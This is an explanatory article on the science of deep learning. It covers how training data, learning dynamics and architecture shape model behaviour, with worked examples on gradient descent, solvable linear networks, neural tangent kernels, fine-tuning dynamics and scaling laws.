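# The science of deep learning: how data, training dynamics and architecture shape model behaviour

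## What determines how a trained network behaves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write the code that trains the network, but they do not choose the weights. Training sets them through many small corrections that bring the network's outputs closer to example data. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of computation, and it is used in current language models, image recognition and protein-structure prediction.

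Since no one writes a trained network's behaviour by hand, its developers have to study the network to learn how it behaves. Most of this research examines the finished network. The "science of deep learning" examines how and why training produced a behaviour, whether anyone could have predicted it, and how a different training run might have avoided it or produced it deliberately.

### Four ingredients and one rule

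*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system. The architecture specifies which operations the network applies, in what order, and where the weights enter. The data are the examples the network is trained on. The objective is a formula that scores the network's outputs on those examples, usually as a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get more wrong. The learning rule determines how the weights change in response to the loss. It includes their starting values, which are usually random, and settings such as the size of each step. In a 2021 lecture, *Opening the black box of deep learning*, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora calls the same four the "control knobs" of the field.

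The basic learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and every step moves the weights against it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A model with a single weight *w* can illustrate a training update. It predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, and it has one training example, *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. The loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient, 4 × (2*w* − 6), is −16. It is negative, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to 5.8 and raised the loss to 31.36,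 and every later step would have raised it further.

Large-scale training applies the same rule, with refinements, to billions of weights at once. It computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, usually taken in random order. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. As Simon and colleagues point out, whoever runs the training can record every weight, gradient and loss value. The process is still hard to understand because the four ingredients interact nonlinearly across a vast number of dimensions.

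### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and through it any component can affect any later one. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. For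 example, the 7-billion-parameter model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented language models, has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens.

A finished model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations, the numbers the network computes along the way, differ with every input. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates features from components such as attention heads and neurons. Components are countable parts of the architecture, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about a variable the model uses. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. *How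 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines it as a sparse part of the network's graph of connections that is responsible for a given behaviour.

### The stages of training a language model

A language model goes through several rounds of training, and each starts from the weights the previous round produced. The architecture mostly stays the same while the data and the objective change.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous corpus. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.11 if it was 90%. This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter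 version took about 56 days to train, including about 47 for pretraining and the two short stages that followed it. The first of these, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and the second used long documents.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining but a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Before fine-tuning, the model can continue almost any text but does little on command. Afterwards, it answers questions and follows instructions. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

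Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. In the recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well with it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Both methods suit qualities that have no single correct answer, such as tone or politeness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says that preference training does little for correctness.

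Reinforcement learning can also use scores that a program assigns. The model makes its own attempts at a task, the program runs a test or checks the answer, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. The model has no example answer to copy, so the result depends heavily on what it could already do. *What Broke & Why* observes that this stage cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in a Qwen model and failed entirely in a Llama model. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's midtraining, which was rich in worked reasoning, so the model already sometimes corrected itself.

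The K2 Team followed its largest model through these stages on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model does tasks through a live command line. The team did its last round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, whereas Olmo 3 does it before. At the end of midtraining, the model passed 37.8% of trials and got stuck in 12.9%, sending interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row. Reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks raised the pass rate to 46.1% but barely reduced the share of trials where the model got stuck, to 11.6%. Fine-tuning reduced that share to below 1%, and the released model passed 70.2% of trials.

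The training data partly explain the change. *K2-Horizon* reports that in the fine-tuning demonstrations for this command-line setup, the agent waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow unchanged output. The terminal examples from the last part of midtraining contain 446 such turns, and the agent waits in none of them. This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only formats what the model has already learned. But some waiting had appeared during reinforcement learning, before the model saw those demonstrations, and comparing successive versions of one model cannot separate the effect of the waiting examples from that of the rest of the fine-tuning data.

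### Why the same ingredients can give different networks

Data, architecture and objective do not fully determine what a network learns, because many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. The result also depends on which of these settings training reaches.

Two models with the same architecture and training data can behave differently because they started from different weights. Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and in every training example both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 give zero loss. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount here, so the difference between them stays constant. From a start at (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0). Both models fit the training data perfectly, but on a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.

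Arora gives a more realistic example, a table of film ratings with most entries missing. A network that builds the table by multiplying two matrices can match the known ratings in infinitely many ways, most of which fill the gaps with nonsense. Gradient descent finds a completion as good as that of a classical method designed for the problem, even though the loss has no term that favours sensible completions. This is an example of inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

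Starting weights also matter in image classifiers. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) compares networks that shared an architecture and made no errors on their training images. Networks did worse on new images if they began with larger random weights or had first trained on partly scrambled labels, and more scrambling lowered performance further.

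Even the order of the training examples can change how a network behaves. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes fine-tuning pretrained image models to judge whether objects were the same or different. Each setup was run five times, varying only how the data fell into batches. In the two setups that generalised best, most runs did well on three sets of unfamiliar images, but one run in one setup and two in the other did much worse on all three. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites work in which flipping a single bit in the starting weights led to a very different final network.

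The random seed used in training hardly affects a network's average accuracy on new data of the same kind, but it sometimes greatly affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports experiments on 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths, all identical apart from the seed. Some pairs differed by more than a percentage point in test accuracy, yet runs that did well on one part of the test data had almost no advantage on another part. Their higher scores were therefore mostly luck with those particular images. The seed can matter more on unfamiliar inputs because solutions that fit the training data equally well have room to differ there.

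### Two questions about one behaviour

A chat model asked where an invented basketball player was born may reply that it has no information, or it may make up a city. We can ask what computation inside the network produces that reply, and why training produced that computation. These questions call for different evidence, and answering one can leave the other unanswered.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active features. They found one feature that responds to names the model can recall facts about and another that responds to names it cannot. When they added a large amount of the "unknown" feature to the residual stream, the smaller model declined to answer nearly every question about unknown people, films, cities and songs.

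Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test and got the same strong effect, but only when they pushed the feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text. Within that range, it hardly changed how often the model declined. The feature can therefore control whether the model declines, but it seems to have little influence in normal use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models and traced the choice between answering and declining to a wider set of components, about 5% of the attention heads and MLPs in the median model. Components in earlier layers build up a push towards answering, and later ones push back towards declining, often too weakly.

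Even if that account is right in every detail, it doesn't explain why a model should end up with a strong push to answer and a weak correction. The explanation has to come from training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces false statements as ordinary statistical errors, wherever a model cannot tell facts from falsehoods. They think the errors persist because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and developers optimise models to do well on evaluations.

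Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had no chat training, but the same features could make the chat model decline to answer. They infer that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism that pretraining had already built. This is plausible, and Gemma's developers did include fine-tuning examples that encourage such refusals. But the inference relies on large interventions of the sort that Che and Li question. A more direct test would be to track the mechanism through saved versions of the model, or to repeat the fine-tuning without the refusal examples.

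Researchers use the term post-hoc for work that begins after a model has learned a behaviour. It covers both analysis of the finished model and repairs to it, such as output filters. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for more research on training itself. They count preference training as a repair when developers use it to suppress a behaviour without asking where it came from. The label refers to timing, so a post-hoc finding, such as Nguyen and colleagues' circuit, can still be correct.

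The questions a researcher can study often depend on what a model's developer releases. Some developers publish only the final weights, and others don't publish even those. The Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams released the final weights along with their training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. K2-Horizon has 380 checkpoints across six models.

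| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | What it needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable mathematical models | Which solution does training reach in a simplified network, and why? | Equations, and small runs to check them |
| Regularities across runs, such as scaling laws | How does performance change with model size, data and computing power? | Results from many comparable runs |
| Observation during training | When does a behaviour or circuit appear? | Checkpoints, and ideally the order of the data |
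| Controlled changes to data or architecture | Does changing this ingredient change the behaviour? | The means to train again, preferably with several seeds |
| Data attribution, including influence functions | Which training examples contributed to a behaviour? | Training data and weights; retrained models to check the estimates |
| Analysis of model internals | What computation produces this output? | Weights and activations |
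| Investigation of a whole pipeline | At which stage did a behaviour enter, and how did it spread? | Data, rewards and checkpoints from every stage |

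## Mathematical models of learning that can be solved exactly

A full-size network has billions of weights whose updates depend on one another, so nobody can work out on paper what values gradient descent will give them. Theorists therefore study simplified networks that they can solve exactly. One approach removes the nonlinear operations between layers, so that the output is a linear function of the input. Another keeps those operations but assumes that the weights move very little, so that the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. In both cases, a formula gives the network's behaviour at every moment of training.

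### Deep linear networks

Without its nonlinear operations, a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. A single matrix could do the same computation, so extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they change how it learns because the output depends on products of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe learning in such a network with two layers of weights.

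The solution starts by using singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, to split the data into independent patterns. In a small example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network receives the name of an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to predict its properties. One pattern in the table of items and properties separates the animals, which move, from the plants, which have roots. Another separates the bird from the fish. Each pattern has a strength *s*, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the table.

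Let *a* be the strength of one pattern as the network has learned it so far. It is the product of two weights, *b* in the first layer and *c* in the second. Gradient descent with very small steps changes *b* at the rate *c*(*s* − *bc*) and *c* at the rate *b*(*s* − *bc*). If the two weights start out equal, their product follows

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *t* is training time, in units set by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, and both are close to zero. It speeds up as *a* grows, then slows again as *a* approaches *s*. The result is an S-shaped curve, where *a*₀ is the starting value:

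*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*) / (e^(2*st*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Setting *a* to half of *s* gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern, *t* = ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1) / (2*s*). Starting from *a*₀ = 0.01, the network learns half of a pattern with *s* = 4 by time ln(399)/8, or about 0.75, and half of a pattern with *s* = 1 by time ln(99)/2, or about 2.30. At time 0.75 it has learned only about 4% of the weaker pattern. The network therefore learns the patterns in steps, strongest first.

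In a network with one layer of weights, by contrast, *a* approaches *s* along a simple exponential, and every pattern reaches its halfway point at nearly the same time.

| Pattern strength *s* | Two layers, *a*₀ = 0.01 | Two layers, *a*₀ = 0.0001 | One layer, *a*₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 0.68 |

The table gives the halfway times, and its middle columns show that starting smaller makes the wait longer. The climb from 10% to 90% of the pattern still takes just as long (about 0.55 for *s* = 4), so the learning curve looks more like a staircase.

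The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs, tiny training steps, and starting weights lined up with the patterns in the data so that the patterns don't interfere with each other. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights still followed the formula closely. They also found that a network with a nonlinear operation (tanh) in its hidden layer had similar learning curves on the same data, but they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

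In hierarchical data, broad distinctions are stronger patterns than fine ones, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. When it has learned what animals have in common but not how they differ, it makes the same predictions for the canary and the salmon. Because the canary can fly, the network's prediction for whether a salmon can fly rises to about a half, although nothing in the data supports this, then falls back to zero as it learns the finer pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They prove that a one-layer network never makes such errors.

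Simon and colleagues describe a "greedy low-rank bias" found across many studies of this kind, meaning that the networks build their solution from a few strong patterns before adding weaker ones. Smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches all strengthen this bias. It may be why gradient descent filled in Arora's table of film ratings so sensibly, since a completion based on a few strong patterns of taste is more plausible than one that uses many weak patterns to fit the known ratings.

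### Linearising in the weights

The other approach keeps the nonlinear operations and approximates the effect of changing the weights. For small changes,

*f*(*x*; *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *w*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀)

where *w*₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) lists how much the output for input *x* changes with each weight. A gradient step on a training example *x*′ then changes the output for any other input *x* by

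−learning rate × *K*(*x*, *x*′) × (slope of the loss at *f*(*x*′)), with *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; *w*₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; *w*₀)

*K* is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much learning on one input changes the network's output on another, and it is large when the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways.

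The two-weight model from the previous section, which predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, is a simple case. The gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights is the input, so *K* is 2 between the training input (1, 1) and itself, and 1 between (1, 1) and the new input (1, 0). When the training prediction rises, the prediction on the new input therefore rises half as much. From weights (0, 0), training raises the training prediction from 0 to 2, so the new prediction rises from 0 to 1. From (1, −1), the training prediction also starts at 0, so the new prediction again rises by 1, this time from 1 to 2. These results match the earlier ones, but we obtained them without tracking the weights.

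Architecture enters through the gradient. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers get wider without limit, *K* no longer depends on which random weights the network happened to start with, and it stays constant throughout training. Only the depth, the nonlinear operation and the variance of the starting weights then matter. Their formula builds the kernel up one layer at a time:

*K* for *L* + 1 layers = (*K* for *L* layers) × *D* + *S*

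Here *D* is the average product of the nonlinear operation's slopes at the two inputs, and *S* is the average product of its values plus a constant for the bias terms. *S* represents learning in the last layer, and the term containing *D* represents learning in the layers below. Changing the nonlinear operation changes both terms, and therefore which inputs the network treats as alike before seeing any data, an inductive bias that can be calculated.

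The kernel also helps predict how well a network generalises. Its principal components are patterns of outputs across the data, each with an eigenvalue λ. When the network is trained with squared error, the error in each component shrinks as e^(−λ*t*). At *t* = 1, about 2% remains in a component with λ = 4 and 37% in one with λ = 1. A network in this regime quickly fits functions made mostly of components with large eigenvalues and fits other functions more slowly. Stopping training early can therefore keep most of the real structure while leaving out some of the noise. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory can predict a linearised network's average test error on any target function from the kernel and the structure of the data.

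### Lazy and rich training

All this holds only while the weights stay close to where they started. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call such training "lazy" and show that it depends on the scale of the model's output and doesn't require great width.

A simple example is the model *f* = α(*w*² − 1)*x*, whose single weight *w* starts at 1, so its output starts at zero. It is trained on one example, *x* = 1 with a target of 2. If α = 1, *w* must rise to 1.73 to fit the example, which increases the gradient of *f* by 73%. If α = 100, *w* only has to reach 1.01, and the gradient increases by 1%. Both models fit the example, but the linear approximation is poor for the first and almost exact for the second. Larger starting weights can have the same effect in many networks, provided the initial output stays small. This might help explain why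 the image classifiers in the previous section did worse when they started from larger weights.

In "rich" training, the weights move far enough to change the network's internal representations. Lazy networks cannot learn features, because the gradients at the starting weights act as a fixed list of features and training only changes how much the network uses each one. If no hidden unit responds to edges at the start, none will by the end. Simon and colleagues note that definitions of feature learning differ, but all require at least that the hidden activations for a given input change during training.

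The same distinction applies to infinitely wide networks. If the final layer's weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, the network becomes lazy. If they shrink as one over the width, the output starts smaller, the weights have to move more, and the network learns features. So the constant kernel that Jacot and colleagues found depends on how they scaled the weights as well as on the width.

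Chizat and colleagues tested how lazy training affects performance. They trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. With small starting weights, the student network's units turned towards the directions of the teacher's units. With large starting weights, the student's units hardly moved, and it did worse on new inputs even though it fitted its training data. The team also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A wide VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a wide ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

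These gaps probably overstate the value of learning features, because the lazy networks also had trouble fitting their training images, scoring only 61.0% and 55.0% on them. Chizat and colleagues trace this to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which some components learn extremely slowly. They cite a linearised network with a purpose-built architecture that reached 77.4%, and two methods with fixed features, either hand-designed or random, that passed 82%. None of these matched ordinary training, which is good evidence that successful image networks are not lazy.

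### Solvable models that learn features

Theorists have recently tried to keep their models nonlinear in both the inputs and the weights. In one family of models, the inputs are random and high-dimensional, and the target depends on only one or a few directions in the input space. For these models, they can prove that a nonlinear network needs fewer examples than any method with a fixed kernel, because the network finds the relevant directions and concentrates on them. Simon and colleagues also list exact results for two-layer networks that square their hidden values, and solvable models of attention, fact memorisation and modular arithmetic.

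Another strategy is to apply results from linear networks to nonlinear ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is linear as long as the set of active units stays the same. The paper uses modules built from deep linear networks, whose training dynamics can be calculated, to describe how the nonlinear network learns features.

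### Is fine-tuning nearly linear?

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and often changes it only slightly, so linearisation is more likely to be accurate there than in training from scratch. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks. They checked for two signs of what they call kernel behaviour, which are that each update changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts and that the gradients stay about the same as they were before fine-tuning. They also calculated the kernel from the pretrained weights and measured how well it solved each task without fine-tuning.

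Malladi and colleagues found that how well the kernel did depended on how they posed the task. To classify film reviews, a developer can put a new classifier on top of the network, or add "It was" and a blank after the review and have the model choose between "great" and "terrible". The kernel did well only with a meaningful prompt like this, and in those cases it often described the course of fine-tuning too. Malladi and colleagues explain that the prompt turns the task into one the model was already trained to do in pretraining. Its first answers are nearly right, so small changes to the weights are enough. They prove that this can produce kernel behaviour in very wide networks.

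This result is fairly narrow, because the models filled in blanks rather than generating long text, and the theory covers only the early steps of Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models. Long fine-tuning that adds new behaviour, such as teaching the K2-Horizon models to wait at the command line, is a harder case.

### How learning one answer changes another

A less demanding analysis looks at one update at a time. Any smooth network is nearly linear over a small enough step, even if its kernel changes a lot over the whole run. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses this to calculate how an update on one example, *u*, changes the log-probabilities that the model gives for another, *o*:

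change for *o* ≈ −learning rate × *A*(*o*) × *K*(*o*, *u*) × *G*(*u*)

*G* is the model's prediction minus the right answer. If a digit classifier gives each of the ten digits 10% and the image shows a 4, *G* is −0.9 for "4" and 0.1 for each other digit. The minus sign at the front reverses these signs, so the update pushes "4" up and the other digits down. *K*, the tangent kernel at the current weights, carries this push over to *o*, and *A* keeps the probabilities adding up to one. In Ren's experiment with handwritten digits, an update on a 4 also made the network more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, but had almost no effect on its response to a 0.

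To add up these effects over many updates, Ren needs only the ranking of how strongly inputs affect one another to stay fairly stable. In the digit network, this ranking stayed fairly stable for most of training, although the kernel changed considerably.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extended the method to language models. Simon and colleagues cite this paper and one by Malladi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear, but the one-step formula would work just as well if fine-tuning were not nearly linear.

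The experiments, which Ren's thesis also describes, fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with good answers. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of various other responses:

- Rephrasings of the trained answer became more likely at first and then less likely. Their similarity to the trained answer pulled them up early on, but this pull weakened as the gap *G* closed, while the trained answer kept taking probability from its rivals.
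- Ungrammatical strings, which have little in common with the trained answer, became less likely from the start.
- Answers to *other* training questions kept becoming more likely, even though they made no sense for the prompt. Ren thinks they got a push from two sides: from their resemblance to the trained answer, and from the updates that taught them as answers to their own questions.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that the last result may explain hallucinations in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from another. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment measured only a rise in the probability of these answers and did not show that the models gave them.

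Ren and Sutherland's account of preference training is better supported. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one, yet after long training both often become less likely. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect". Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and an update pushes down the last. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained about ten, about six of them from the second token. If the second token was part of the preferred response, the update has made that token less likely.

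Preference training also pushes the preferred response up, and Ren's algebra shows that the squeeze cancels out if both pushes apply to a single token after the same text. But real responses diverge after a few words, so the pushes then act in different contexts. The theory predicts that the lost probability should go to the outputs that were already most likely. Ren and Sutherland tested this by tracking a sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position. This sequence became steadily more likely while the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely.

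*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. Updates against rejected responses make the model's errors grow fastest in the directions of highest curvature. This analysis implies that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that discourages high curvature, should weaken the effect.

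### What a solved model can establish

Solving a model can prove that a mechanism is sufficient. Deep linear networks learn in steps although they contain no nonlinear operations, so depth and small starting weights are enough to produce steps. The formula also shows that doubling the strength roughly halves the waiting time, while smaller starting weights lengthen it only logarithmically.

These results don't prove that sudden improvements in large language models have the same cause, because other mechanisms can also produce them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need predictions on which they differ. For example, if the S-curve account is right, shrinking the starting weights should lengthen the plateau without changing how long the climb takes. Researchers need measurements during training to find out whether real language models learn in this order, and whether such theory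 explains grokking (generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data).

Critics can fairly object that these models are too primitive. The deep linear network has no attention and assumes uncorrelated inputs, whereas the inputs in language are correlated. Some theorists share this concern. Malladi and colleagues write that current theory "at first sight, seems too primitive" to explain fine-tuning, and Chizat and colleagues doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep learning.

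Simon and colleagues, who hope to build a "mechanics" of learning from such results, reply that physicists also began with simple cases, such as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, and gained intuitions from them about much more complicated systems. They add that any complete theory of deep learning will have to cover simple networks as well.

The squeezing effect supports their reply, since a calculation about a single layer of weights correctly predicted where probability would go in a language model. But physicists have systematic ways to correct the oscillator when it is too simple for a system, and deep learning theory has no general equivalent. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each of the nonlinear models describes only part of how networks learn, and that no common framework connects them yet.

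## Regularities found across many training runs

Researchers can also look for laws of learning without solving equations, by training many full networks that differ in size, settings or random seed and finding patterns in the results. Simon and colleagues compare such patterns to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in measurements long before anyone could derive them.

### Scaling laws for loss

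A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's final loss from the size of the training run. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and used the results to design a larger model named Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E*, the irreducible loss, would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict every next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished runs.

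Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, *N*^α is about 1,350 and *D*^β is about 5,863, so

*L* ≈ 1.817 + 482.01/1,350 + 2085.43/5,863 ≈ 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

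| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite model | Loss from finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.281 | 0.356 | 2.45 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | 0 | 0.356 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The model in the last row is the same size as Chinchilla. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token, compared with 8% for the model in the first row.

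Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. A law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured growing the model much faster than the data, and as a result developers trained early language models on too little data. Hoffmann's team later fitted a new formula, but its fitting program stopped too early, so the formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected formula favours about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, with model and data growing at nearly the same rate.

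Recent scaling laws extrapolate well when the training recipe stays the same. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to small particle-physics models and uses it to predict the losses of five later models to within 0.7%, although the largest used 113 times as much computation as any run in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) extrapolates to 1,000 times as much computation, using a formula that also accounts for batch size and was more accurate than the Chinchilla formula. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends prediction to the whole loss curve. Among models with the same number of tokens per parameter, the loss at any fixed fraction of training follows a power law with the same exponent, so unfinished runs can help to fit the law.

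The Chinchilla formula now looks too simple. It assumes that the model sees every token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, but developers often repeat data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose regression methods predicted held-out Chinchilla runs better than the formula did, although their fits are hard to interpret. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) had more success with formulas in which model size and data interact, especially for models trained on unusually few or many tokens.

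Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. When they kept the best of 4 configurations at each size, they saw no scaling law. The law was visible but imprecise with the best of 64, and accurate with the best of 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of configurations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

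Even with good tuning, extrapolating too far is risky. The terms for finite size and finite data shrink as runs grow, so a distant forecast depends mostly on *E*, which small runs barely constrain. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two transformer designs, one that rescales the internal vectors before each sublayer ("pre-norm") and one that rescales them after it ("post-norm"). Post-norm seemed to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than they had tested if each design had its own *E*, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had measured.

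Theorists can calculate the exponents for some of the linearised networks in the previous section, but Simon and colleagues report that no framework reliably predicts them for real networks from the data and architecture. Candidate explanations for their values include the number of dimensions along which the data vary and power laws within the tasks. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

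### Predicting benchmark scores and behaviour

Scores on particular tasks are much harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed mostly noise or no trend. The text used to measure loss could also change which training corpus looked better. On a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked better than C4 when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

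Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. In one study, a reading-comprehension task showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in another study with a wider range. Noisy tests are another cause. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks had larger errors on the tasks with noisier scores.

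*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss leaves out useful information and that no simple curve fits every task. It instead predicts task performance with a neural network, whose average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual S-shaped curves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions.

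Researchers can sometimes choose between architectures by loss alone, without predicting scores. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. Their pre-norm and post-norm models fitted this pattern on several tasks. The method fails when the training data change, so researchers cannot use it to determine which dataset produces better abilities.

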